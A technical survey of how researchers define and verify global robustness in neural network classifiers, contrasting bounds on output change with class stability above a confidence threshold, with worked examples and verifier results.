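# Definitions of global robustness for neural network classifiers: stable classes or bounded output change

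## Why robustness cannot be required at every input

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, to one class from a fixed list. Changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice can change the class. Researchers call an input built to do this an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust when small changes to the input do not change the class it assigns. Most work on proving robustness checks one input at a time. Global robustness is more ambitious because it requires a single guarantee for every input the network could receive. It matters most where nobody can list the inputs in advance. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, had autonomous vehicles in mind and tested their methods on a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft.

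No classifier that uses more than one class can be robust at every input, which is the obvious way to define global robustness. The definitions in the literature weaken this requirement in different ways.

### Scores, margin and confidence

A classifier is a function that maps an input x to one score (or logit) per class. The predicted class, written class(x), is the one with the highest score. Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

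The margin is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, call this quantity "class confidence", which invites confusion, because other researchers use "confidence" for a probability. They get the probability from the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

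The softmax confidence is the largest of these numbers, the one for the predicted class. With two classes, a margin of m gives a softmax confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so either number determines the other. With three or more classes, the confidence also depends on the remaining scores.

A minimal example has one input x between −5 and 5 and two classes, A and B, with scores x and 0. The network predicts A when x ≥ 0 and B when x < 0. Its decision boundary, where the class changes, is x = 0, and its margin is |x|. At x = 3 the margin is 3 and the softmax confidence is about 0.95. At x = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 and the confidence is about 0.52, barely above the minimum of 0.5. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two scores, without the limits on x, to separate two of the definitions.

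"Small change" also needs a meaning. The usual measures are norms of the difference between two inputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on an image lets every pixel move by up to 0.1 at once. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Neither suits every change that a person would call small: shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can alter a great many pixel values by a lot. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore treat shifts, brightness changes and blacked-out patches as perturbations in their own right. In what follows, ε is the permitted distance under whichever norm is in use. (The papers disagree about letters, and several of them use ε for the change in the output.)

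A classifier is locally robust at a chosen input x₀ if every input within ε gets the same class as x₀:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(x′) = class(x₀)

With ε = 1, the network in the example is locally robust at x₀ = 3, because every number from 2 to 4 gets class A. It is not locally robust at x₀ = 0.4, because −0.6 is within 1 of x₀ and gets class B. Local robustness fails at every point less than 1 away from the boundary, and these points make up a fifth of the domain. This happens even though the network is about as well behaved as a classifier can be.

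### What local robustness leaves open

A proof of local robustness at x₀ covers only the ball around x₀. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that image spaces have too many dimensions for a finite set of such balls to cover, and that robustness in the checked balls implies nothing about the others. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found empirically that the verified regions around reference inputs were too small to allow verification of test-set inputs. Local proofs can therefore leave even ordinary held-out data uncovered, without any attack or sensor fault.

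Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give two objections to running the local check on each input as it arrives. The check is too slow to run live in most practical systems. Engineers also sometimes have to show that a system will stay safe over a future stretch of time, for instance that a vehicle will not collide with anything in the next three seconds, and they cannot check inputs that do not exist yet.

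The objection about speed has weakened. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train networks that can be checked live with almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. The check uses a limit, computed in advance, on how steeply the scores can change anywhere in the input space. Making the check faster does not answer the objection about future inputs.

Katz and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that someone has to choose ε for each point. An input far from any border between classes ought to tolerate a large change, while for an input near a border even a tiny ε may be acceptable. A global definition would replace these choices with one ε for the entire domain, but that ε would still have to apply to the points near a border.

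### The simplest global version, and why it fails

The direct generalization lets both inputs vary:

for all x, x′ in the domain: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(x) = class(x′)

If a classifier is locally robust at every input, any two inputs within ε of each other must share a class. On a connected domain (one that is all in one piece), only a constant classifier satisfies this requirement.

Suppose a classifier gives every input the same class as all inputs within ε of it, and take any two inputs a and b. If the domain is a box, as it is for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the straight line from a to b stays inside it. Mark evenly spaced points p₀ = a, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ = b along this line, with n ≥ ‖a − b‖/ε so that neighbouring points are at most ε apart. Each point then has the same class as the next, so a and b share a class. Since a and b were arbitrary, the classifier gives the same answer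 everywhere.

The argument also holds for any connected domain, even if the straight line from a to b leaves it. Let S be the set of points that can be reached from a in steps of at most ε that each land in the domain. Any point of the domain within ε of a point in S is also in S, so S and the rest of the domain are both open. A connected domain cannot be split into two non-empty open parts, and S contains a, so the rest is empty and b can be reached from a.

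In the example with ε = 1, a walk from −3 to 3 in unit steps gives class B at −3, −2 and −1 and class A at 0, so the step from −1 to 0 breaks the property. For images under the ℓ∞ norm, the walk is short. Two images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so with ε = 0.1, ten steps of cross-fading turn any image into any other. If the two images have different classes, the class must change during at least one of those steps. With ε = 0.001 the walk takes a thousand steps, but the class must still change along the way.

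The proof doesn't depend on any property of the network. It applies equally to a decision tree or a lookup table, and better training could not fix the problem. The verification papers mostly give a shorter version of the same point. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, for example, observe that some inputs always lie close to a decision boundary and violate the property.

The proof requires the domain to be in one piece. If we remove the inputs strictly between −1 and 1 from the example, the network satisfies the property for every ε below 2. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods that use such gaps. They split the input space by categorical features, which take one of a few separate values, and compare only inputs from the same part. However, the proof still applies within each part, so a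 network that satisfies the property can change class only when a category changes. That might be tolerable for checking fairness, which is what the two methods do. But it rules out any classifier whose continuous inputs can change the class by themselves, which is the normal case in robustness work.

In digital images, a pixel stored in eight bits takes only 256 values, spaced 1/255 apart. For ε below 1/255, the property holds under the ℓ∞ norm, but only because no two different images are close enough to compare. For ε of 1/255 or more, the earlier argument applies again, because the walk can move one brightness level at a time.

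### Two runs of one network

Any definition that replaces robustness at every input must still compare two inputs that both range over the whole domain. Local robustness at x₀ can be refuted by running the network on one bad x′, since x₀ and its class are known beforehand. Refuting global robustness takes a pair of runs, which is why computer scientists call it a 2-safety property. The idea comes from program security, where researchers compare two executions that differ only in a secret to show that the program does not leak it.

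The standard way to check such a property is to treat two copies of the program as one larger program. Katz and colleagues did this for neural networks. They encoded two identical copies of the network with inputs x and x′, constrained the inputs to be within the permitted distance of each other, and used a solver to search for values that break the desired relation between the two outputs. Any solution gives a pair of inputs that is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the property holds.

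Verifying global robustness takes a lot of computation. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero), and in the worst case the solver has to check every combination, which is 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Global robustness requires a second copy of the network, which raises this to 2²ⁿ. Solvers can normally skip many cases because most ReLUs cannot switch state within a small neighbourhood, but far fewer stay fixed over a large domain. In 2017 the solver of Katz and colleagues could handle several hundred nodes for local robustness and a few dozen for global robustness.

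Much of the later progress came from linking the two copies more tightly. A verifier that bounds each copy separately loses the information that the two inputs were close. Wang, Huang and Zhu give an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons, where the inputs may differ by 0.1 in each coordinate. The true difference between the two outputs never exceeds 0.2. When they split the network into smaller pieces to save time and link the copies only at the input and output, the method guarantees only a bound of 1.5, because each output separately ranges from 0 to 1.5. When they add a variable for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron, the same method guarantees 0.3. Their full method certified a real network of more than 5,000 neurons within five hours, while the exact methods they compared it against could not finish networks of more than 64 neurons in a day.

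Recent verifiers still use this idea. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the difference variables relational neurons. When a bound is too loose, they split the problem by the sign of one of these differences. The 2026 method of Athavale and colleagues analyzes both runs in lock-step and tracks the difference between them. It proved a global property for a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs. That network is still small, but the earlier technique they compare against had reached only 15 ReLUs.

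### Ways out, and no agreement on which

If the class has to change somewhere, a usable definition has to allow it. One option is to limit how much the network's outputs can change between nearby inputs, so that two neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary can have different classes as long as their scores are similar. The other is to require the class to stay the same except at inputs where the network's confidence is low.

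*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes avoiding the problem by requiring only that a random pair of nearby inputs satisfy the property with high probability. The proposal is meant for non-adversarial settings. It would not be enough against an attacker, who would search for the rare pairs that violate the property rather than draw pairs at random.

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, analysed more than 400 papers and found no agreed definition of global robustness. The definitions they list include limits on output change, a classifier that may decline to answer, and a minimum confidence for each class. They also list averages of local robustness over a test set, which guarantee nothing about unseen inputs. A draft international standard they cite distinguishes local from global robustness by whether it covers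 part of the input space or all of it. This distinction doesn't specify how the network must behave in that region. They end their discussion by calling for further work on a precise definition.

Two years later, the term still had no settled definition. Fukuda and colleagues define global robustness as a limit on the change in an output. In a 2026 paper that appeared within a few months of Fukuda and colleagues' paper, Athavale and colleagues define it by whether confident predictions keep their class. They also report that there is no standardized set of benchmarks for global robustness, so they had to assemble test networks from earlier papers.

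## Global robustness as a limit on output change

Katz and colleagues require that a small change to the input, anywhere in the domain, changes the network's scores only slightly. This definition avoids the boundary problem because it doesn't refer to the class.

### Three ways to state the limit

Their version fixes an input distance ε and an output limit Δ:

for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ |score_ℓ(x) − score_ℓ(x′)| < Δ for every class ℓ

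D can be the whole input space or a region of it. Katz and colleagues write "confidence" instead of "score", but they define it as the value of the class's output neuron, with no softmax. *Reluplex* (2017), in which the same group had earlier introduced the solver of that name, has nearly the same condition, but uses the ℓ∞ norm and allows the change to equal Δ.

The 2022 twin-network paper by Wang and colleagues turns this yes-or-no question into a measurement. They fix ε, pick one output, and look for the smallest Δ that works, which is the largest change in that output over all permitted pairs. Taking the largest result over all the outputs gives the worst change in the output vector f(x):

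Δ*(ε) = the maximum of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ over all x, x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

A network meets the 2017 condition for every Δ above Δ*(ε) and for no smaller one.

The third form is a global Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x, x′ in D

If x and x′ are at most ε apart, the right-hand side is at most Kε. So a network with constant K satisfies the output-change bound with Δ = Kε for every ε.

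A bound Δ on the output change at one distance ε does not bound the Lipschitz constant K, because the scores can change abruptly within that distance. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and is flat everywhere else. At ε = 0.5, the score changes by at most 0.1, but the Lipschitz constant is 100, so Kε is 50, which is five hundred times too large. If the domain is a box, a bound at one ε also gives bounds at longer distances. Two inputs 3ε apart can be joined by three steps of length ε, so their scores differ by at most 3Δ.

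In the one-input example, where the scores are x and 0, all three forms agree at ε = 0.5. The measured worst change is 0.5 for class A's score and 0 for class B's. The 2017 condition therefore holds for any Δ above 0.5, and the *Reluplex* version also holds at Δ = 0.5. The Lipschitz constant is 1, which gives Kε = 0.5. The inputs −0.2 and 0.2 get different classes, which the definition permits because their A scores differ by only 0.4.

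The numbers change if the bound applies to probabilities instead of scores. The softmax probability of A rises fastest at the boundary, so the worst pair of inputs at ε = 0.5 is −0.25 and 0.25, where the probability rises by 0.124, from 0.438 to 0.562. The slope of the probability never exceeds 0.25, so Kε is 0.125.

Δ also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores by ten doesn't change any predicted class, but it raises K to 10 and the worst change to 5. A value of Δ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the scores usually are.

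### The case for limiting output change

The definition uses one ε and one Δ for the entire domain, which was its main attraction for Katz and colleagues. It needs no threshold for how confident a prediction must be to count, and it does not depend on how the scores determine the class. It therefore applies unchanged to ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system on which the group tested its solver, where the lowest score determines the class.

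A limit on output change also works for networks that have no classes. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of a network that controls a car's speed. The network should take similar actions in similar surroundings, but its output is an acceleration, which is a number, so a definition based on classes does not apply.

Wang and colleagues show what such a bound can do in a simulation of one car following another. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a 24 × 48 camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to set the acceleration. From an analysis of the controller, they found that the car always stays safe if the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. (Safe distances run from 0.5 to 1.9 in the same units.) They then split the error into two parts:

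- The network makes mistakes on unperturbed images. Its worst error on their dataset was 0.0730.
- The image may be slightly perturbed. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, they certified that the estimate moves by at most 0.0568.

The total is 0.1298, which is below 0.14, so they conclude that the car is safe.

This is a good argument for the definition, because a proof about the whole car can use the bound on the network directly. Its weakness is that the first number is the worst error on the images they had. An unperturbed image with a larger error would break the argument, and no bound on output change can rule one out. Their simulations fit the conclusion. In more than 1,000 minutes of driving with adversarial perturbations of 2/255, the error never left the permitted range. At 5/255 it sometimes did, though the car stayed safe, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an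 unsafe state.

The same reasoning applies to any component that uses the scores later. If the component multiplies changes in its input by at most L, its output changes by at most LΔ. This covers a program that averages the scores with those from another sensor, or one that ranks the classes and passes the scores on to a person. A guarantee that the predicted class stays the same would protect neither program, because the scores could still change a lot.

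Finally, the definition gives one number for a network at a chosen ε. An engineer can calculate it before deployment and compare it with a requirement, or with the number for a retrained version. (The comparison is fair only if both versions use the same scale for their scores.)

In 2017, checking the limit globally took too much computation, so Katz and colleagues, who had proposed it, recommended checking it around individual points for the time being. They tested five points on one ACAS Xu network with ε = 0.018. All five satisfied a limit of 0.03, four satisfied 0.02, and three satisfied 0.01. Because one point failed at 0.02, no global Δ of 0.02 or less can hold for that network. One of the successful proofs, for a single point, took 38,161 seconds (more than ten hours) on one machine.

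### Multiplying layer norms

The cheapest way to get a global bound is to compute one number per layer and multiply them. A layer takes its input x to ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. For two inputs x and x′, the constants cancel, so the gap between the two runs before the ReLU is W(x − x′). Under the ℓ∞ norm, no entry of this gap can exceed the largest input gap times the largest row sum of W, counting all weights as positive. That row sum is the layer's norm, ‖W‖. The ReLU cannot widen the gap, because |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers. Each layer therefore multiplies gaps by at most its norm, and for n layers

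K ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

The example network of Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, works like this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)

output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

The absolute values of the weights in each row of the first layer sum to 1.5, so its norm is 1.5. The second layer has a single row with weights 1 and −1, so its norm is 2. The product of the norms is 3, so K ≤ 3, and at ε = 0.1 the bound on output change is Δ = 0.3.

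The true constant is 2. When all three ReLUs are active, the output is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. No other combination of active and inactive ReLUs gives a steeper slope. The product is too large because it adds two worst cases that cannot happen together, since x₂ has to go up to raise h₁ by the full 0.15 and down to lower h₂ by the same amount.

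How much the product overshoots depends on the norm. Under the ℓ₂ norm, the first layer stretches every gap by √1.25, and the second stretches gaps by at most √2. Their product, about 1.58, equals the network's true ℓ₂ constant. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 in two coordinates has an ℓ₂ length of at most 0.141, so Δ ≈ 0.224 for the original problem, which is much tighter than 0.3. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ₂ would not usually help for images, because it multiplies the limit on the input change by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 28 for a picture with 784 pixels.

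The calculation needs only the weights and does not require a search through combinations of ReLUs. It also does not depend on D, so the bound holds for every input, including ones that could never occur. But the errors multiply across layers, so if every layer's norm is 20% too large, the bound for ten layers is about six times too large.

One remedy is to train the network so that the bound is small. Ducoffe (2024), in slides on verifying neural networks, lists constraints on the weights as a way to limit the Lipschitz constant and make a network more resilient to perturbations. The networks of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, described earlier, also rely on a global limit on steepness. Researchers disagree about whether such a limit reduces accuracy too much.

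### Following two runs through the network

The interleaving twin-network encoding of Wang and colleagues tracks the gap between two copies of the network at every neuron. It takes longer than multiplying norms but loses less information. As an example, take the small network above, with inputs between −1 and 1 and input gaps d₁ and d₂ each between −0.1 and 0.1.

1. Before the ReLUs, the gaps at the two hidden neurons are g₁ = d₁ + 0.5d₂ and g₂ = −0.5d₁ + d₂. Both lie between −0.15 and 0.15.
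2. The gap r after a ReLU depends on the state of the two copies. If both are active, r = g. If both are inactive, r = 0. If only one is active, r is somewhere in between. An exact treatment needs a separate case for each state, so the method replaces them with two straight lines that enclose every possibility. Here the lines are 0.5g − 0.075 ≤ r ≤ 0.5g + 0.075.
3. The gap at the output neuron before its ReLU is r₁ − r₂, which is at most 0.5(g₁ − g₂) + 0.15. Since g₁ − g₂ = 1.5d₁ − 0.5d₂, which is at most 0.2, the gap is at most 0.25.
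4. The output neuron has a ReLU too. In the worked example, its gap enters with a range of −0.3 to 0.3, and the corresponding upper line gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.275.

By symmetry, the output changes by at most 0.275 in either direction. The 0.25 from step 3 was already a valid and slightly tighter bound, because a ReLU never widens a gap. The improvement over 0.3 comes from step 3, which keeps g₁ and g₂ as formulas in the same d₁ and d₂. A version that handles one layer at a time and passes on only the range of each gap gets 0.3, the same as the layer-norm result. Without links between the hidden neurons, the same straight-line approach only shows that the change is between −2.85 and 1.5.

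For real networks, Wang and colleagues work forward through the layers, bounding each neuron and its gap by solving a small optimization problem that covers only the two or three layers up to that neuron. They approximate most ReLUs with straight lines and treat exactly only those where the lines are least accurate. The number of problems then grows in proportion to the number of neurons, instead of doubling with each neuron.

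They tried this on five networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001, and on three that recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε = 2/255. They compared it with the Reluplex solver and an exact optimizer that uses an on/off variable for every ReLU. The last three rows give results for the first of the two digit outputs they report.

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex solver | Exact optimizer | Twin-network method | True worst change | Certified bound |
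|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 1,416 | – | – | 4.8 h | at least 0.347 | 0.578 |
| 3,872 | – | – | 3.3 h | at least 0.453 | 0.874 |
| 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

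Where the true value is known, the certified bound exceeds it by 13% to 40%. For the larger networks, the "at least" figures come from attacking images in the dataset, so the true value lies between the figures in the last two columns. For the largest network, the certified bound is almost three times the attack's result. The attack may have missed worse pairs, or the bound may be loose, but the experiment does not establish which.

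The figure of 1.521 is the possible change in one digit's score when no pixel changes by more than 2/255. Whether that is large depends on the usual gap between the top two scores, which Wang and colleagues do not report. A change of that size is reassuringly small if the gap is usually ten, but it could change the predicted class if the gap is usually one.

### Splitting on the sign of a gap

SABRE, the 2026 verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, checks what they call (ε, δ)-global robustness. They take this property from the twin-network paper. It is the output-change bound for one chosen output under the ℓ∞ norm, with δ in place of this report's Δ. Covering a whole classifier would take one proof per output.

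SABRE starts from the same kind of straight-line bounds. When they are too loose, it splits the problem on the sign of a neuron's gap g. The split helps because r always lies between 0 and g. Once the sign of g is known, the lines r = 0 and r = g enclose the possibilities exactly, and the extra 0.075 from step 2 disappears.

The small network shows the effect. Splitting on the signs of both g₁ and g₂ gives four cases:

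- If g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≤ 0, then r₁ − r₂ is at most g₁ − g₂, which is at most 0.2.
- If both are at least 0, then r₁ − r₂ is at most g₁, which is at most 0.15.
- If both are at most 0, then r₁ − r₂ is at most −g₂, which in this case is at most 0.125.
- If g₁ ≤ 0 and g₂ ≥ 0, then r₁ − r₂ is at most 0.

The largest of these is 0.2, the true answer, where the unsplit lines gave 0.25.

For larger networks, some true properties cannot be proved even after every possible split, because r can still be anything between 0 and g when the sign of g is known. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method incomplete. They accept this because splitting on gaps usually tightens the bounds faster than the conventional approach, which splits on whether a single copy's ReLU is active.

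The tests included 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN, an earlier verifier that does no splitting, settled 115 of them. SABRE settled another 204, leaving 498 (61%) unsettled when time ran out. The gain was largest on ACAS Xu, where SABRE settled 67 problems that RaVeN could not. Two versions that split on single copies settled only 12 and 9 such problems.

The result was reversed on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, where SABRE settled 23 problems and the other two versions settled 28 and 31. SABRE fell behind on the smallest perturbations. At ε = 1/256 it settled 5 problems while the others settled 16 each, but at ε = 3/256 it settled 8 and they settled 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that a split has less to remove when the gaps are small, and that this CIFAR network is harder because an unusually large number of its ReLUs can be either active or inactive.

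The image results are much less global than the name of the property suggests. For ACAS Xu, the domain D comes from the operating ranges in the original benchmark. For images, D is a small box around one seed image, with a limit of between 2/256 and 12/256 on how far each pixel may differ from the seed. The proof compares all pairs within that box, which is more than local robustness does, but it doesn't cover images outside the box. The 2022 results for digits cover much more of the input space at a similar network size, although any bound was enough there, while SABRE's task was to prove a specific one.

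### "Stability" in engineering usage

Engineers often call this property stability. In MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the company's MATLAB software, a network is globally stable if any two inputs within ε of each other give outputs within Δ of each other. That is the output-change bound. Global robustness in the same example is a different requirement:

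for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x) − truth(x′)‖ ≤ Δ

where truth(x′) is the correct output at x′.

MathWorks defines stability by comparing a network's outputs with each other, and robustness by comparing them with the correct answer. It recommends applying both to a classifier's scores, because a network can have decision boundaries without being vulnerable to adversarial examples. It also uses "stability" for a class that stays the same throughout a region.

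Robustness in this sense implies stability with twice the limit. Both f(x) and f(x′) are within Δ of truth(x′), so they are within 2Δ of each other. Checking robustness directly requires knowing the correct output everywhere, which is rarely possible. ACAS Xu is an exception because it has a lookup table to compare the networks against.

The MathWorks example tests stability by cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 12 parts, which makes 248,832 boxes, and bounding how much the scores can vary within each box. The largest bound is about 205,590, and MathWorks leaves it to the user to decide whether that is small enough. The permitted input change is not small either, since each box spans about 5,000 feet of distance and 30 degrees in each of two angles. The class provably stays the same in 35.5% of the boxes, and the advice in all of these is "clear of conflict". In the rest, the check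 found no violations but could not prove that the class stays the same. A finer grid would raise the percentage, but boxes that a decision boundary cuts through can never pass.

Two inputs can be close together and still fall in different boxes, so the example repeats the calculation with overlapping grids. The text describes grids shifted by half a box, but the printed code mistakenly shifts them by a whole box, back onto the original grid, and the largest bound is the same to five digits. The original grid is still enough to bound the change between nearby inputs. Neighbouring boxes share at least a corner, so the scores at two nearby inputs can each differ from the scores at the shared point by at most 205,590, and from each other by at most twice that.

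The term probably comes from aviation certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes the stability of learning algorithms and trained models in the objectives of its AI Concept Paper. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied whether formal proofs could meet those objectives and published the results in *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023). The Concept Paper and the MathWorks example also both use the phrase "operational design domain" for the inputs that a system must handle. None of this proves that MathWorks took its formulas from EASA. EASA says the second issue of the Concept Paper is not yet definitive guidance.

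In slides on the ForMuLA project, Cofer (2023) lists stability and robustness as separate properties. The project checked both on a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life. That network outputs a number, so here too the difference between the terms cannot be that one concerns scores and the other classes.

International standards use the words in yet another way. A draft from ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards bodies, defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A network whose scores change slightly would not meet this definition if the scores are the output, but it could if the output is the class. The published standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023), has separate entries for stability and sensitivity, and an output-change bound seems to fit better under sensitivity. One task of EASA's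 *MLEAP Project* (2023) was to align the agency's definitions with those of ISO/IEC. For now, calling a network "globally stable" could mean either of the two properties this literature is trying to distinguish, stable classes or bounded output change.

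## Global robustness as an unchanged class for confident inputs

Users of a classifier often see only the class, so changes in the scores may not matter if the class stays the same. The class-stability property requires every input to keep its class under every permitted change, unless the network classifies that input with low confidence.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen published a version of this definition for neural networks in 2024, as did Athavale and colleagues. The two versions differ mainly in how they measure confidence.

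### A threshold on the margin or on the probability

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen set a threshold μ on the margin:

for all x in D and every permitted perturbation x′ of x: margin(x) ≥ μ ⟹ class(x′) = class(x)

This definition applies to one class at a time, so a digit classifier can have one confidence threshold for images it classifies as 5 and another for images it classifies as 0.

Athavale and colleagues set a threshold τ on the softmax confidence:

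for all x, x′ in D with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i: confidence(x) > τ ⟹ class(x′) = class(x)

Each input feature has its own limit εᵢ. For a categorical feature, such as a person's occupation, the distance is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't, so any limit below 1 keeps the feature fixed.

In both formulas, only x has to be confident. If the network classifies x as a cat with high confidence and x′ as a dog with low confidence, the pair violates the property. Since either input in a pair can be x, the two can have different classes only when the confidence of both predictions is below the threshold.

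If the scores vary continuously, the top two are equal at a decision boundary, so the margin there is 0 and the softmax confidence is at most 0.5. Continuity alone therefore guarantees low confidence at the boundary itself. The property also limits how confident the network can be within ε of the boundary.

### Origin in security classifiers

Athavale and colleagues credit the idea to *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021). Chen's group trained classifiers to detect Twitter spam and websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. People who want to evade such a classifier change whichever features are easy to change, rather than changing every feature slightly. For instance, one feature of the mining sites was the use of a hash function from a known list, which an attacker can hide by renaming the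 function.

Chen and colleagues call these low-cost features, and they let the attacker set them to any value at all:

for all x, x′ that differ only in low-cost features: probability of "malicious" at x ≥ 0.98 ⟹ x′ is also classified as malicious

(The 0.98 is the threshold they used for the mining sites.) The property works in one direction only, because evasion means making something malicious look harmless. Chen's group also used a threshold to preserve accuracy. Low-cost features help the classifier when nobody is attacking it, so they wanted these features to keep some influence over borderline cases without changing the result for a site that the classifier was almost sure was malicious. In a variant for several groups of low-cost features, an attacker has to change something in every group before a confident detection can fail.

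The classifiers were sums of logical rules instead of neural networks. Each rule adds a number to the score if its conditions hold, and a score of 0 or more means malicious. During training, a verifier searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the property, and the trainer adjusts the rules so that the pair no longer does. These steps repeat until the verifier finds no more pairs. To speed this up, the trainer enforces a stricter condition that limits how much the low-cost features can lower the score. If the probability comes from the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89. A site with at least that score is still classified as malicious after its low-cost features change, provided the change lowers the score by no more than 3.89.

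Chen and colleagues trained one classifier of Twitter accounts to satisfy five global properties at once. Compared with a standard model that satisfied none of them, its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher. These differences are small, but the task had only a few features, most of them meaningful. An image has hundreds of pixels and no obvious division into those that are cheap to change and those that are expensive, so the neural network versions limit the size or kind of change instead.

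### The minimal robust margin

If the class-stability property holds at one threshold, it also holds at every higher one, because a higher threshold covers fewer inputs. The most informative threshold is therefore the lowest one at which the property holds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call it the minimal globally robust bound; here it is called the minimal robust margin. They liken finding it to finding the largest ball around an input in which the class stays the same, rather than to checking a ball of a given size.

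Take the one-input network with scores x and 0, and let ε = 0.5. An input at 0.4 can move to −0.1 and change class, so a threshold of 0.4 is too low. An input at 0.5 can get only as far as 0, which is still class A. The minimal robust margin is 0.5, which corresponds to a softmax confidence of about 0.62. (On the other side, −0.5 can reach 0 and change from B to A, so the threshold for B must be slightly above 0.5. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen handle such cases by adding the smallest step that the computer can represent. The softmax version doesn't need this step because its inequality is strict.)

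If no permitted perturbation changes the class, the minimal robust margin is practically zero. If the perturbation can turn any image into any other, the minimal robust margin is just above the largest margin the network produces, so no input qualifies and the guarantee is vacuous.

For this reason, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report their results as a percentage of the largest possible margin. Unlike the output-change bound, this percentage doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In the example, the minimal robust margin is 0.5 and the largest margin is 5, so the percentage is 10%. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margins to 5 and 50 but leaves the percentage at 10%.

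Some changes of class are worse than others. An engineer might accept a perturbed image of a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck. The targeted version of the definition replaces class(x′) = class(x) with class(x′) ≠ t, where t is the forbidden class, and each t has its own minimal margin. In one of the digit networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested, blacking out a 5 × 5 square cannot turn a 5 into a 4 if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a change from 5 to 0 takes a margin above 13. An untargeted guarantee for the digit 5 would have to use the largest of the nine margins, and it would not show if most of them were much smaller.

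### The case for protecting the class

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that a limit on output change cannot show whether the class changes, which is what matters in a classifier. For example, the certified change of 1.521 in a digit's score, mentioned earlier, does not show whether the class changes. Unlike such a limit, the minimal robust margin shows this directly.

Once a verifier has computed the minimal margin, checking a new input takes one run of the network and one comparison. An input whose own margin reaches the minimal margin is locally robust. No solver has to run while the system is operating, which answers the objection that local checks are too slow for live use. The guarantee also covers inputs that were unknown at verification time. It does not make predictions correct, since a network that confidently classifies every cat as a dog can still have a very small minimal margin.

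The formula does not need a distance between inputs, either. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe a perturbation as a function with adjustable settings. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and that number is the setting. Occlusion sets the pixels in a square to zero, and its settings are the square's position and size. For rotation, the setting is the angle. The user gives a range for each setting, and the guarantee covers every combination within the ranges. An output-change bound could use the same perturbations, but the verifiers for it have mostly dealt with the ℓ∞ norm.

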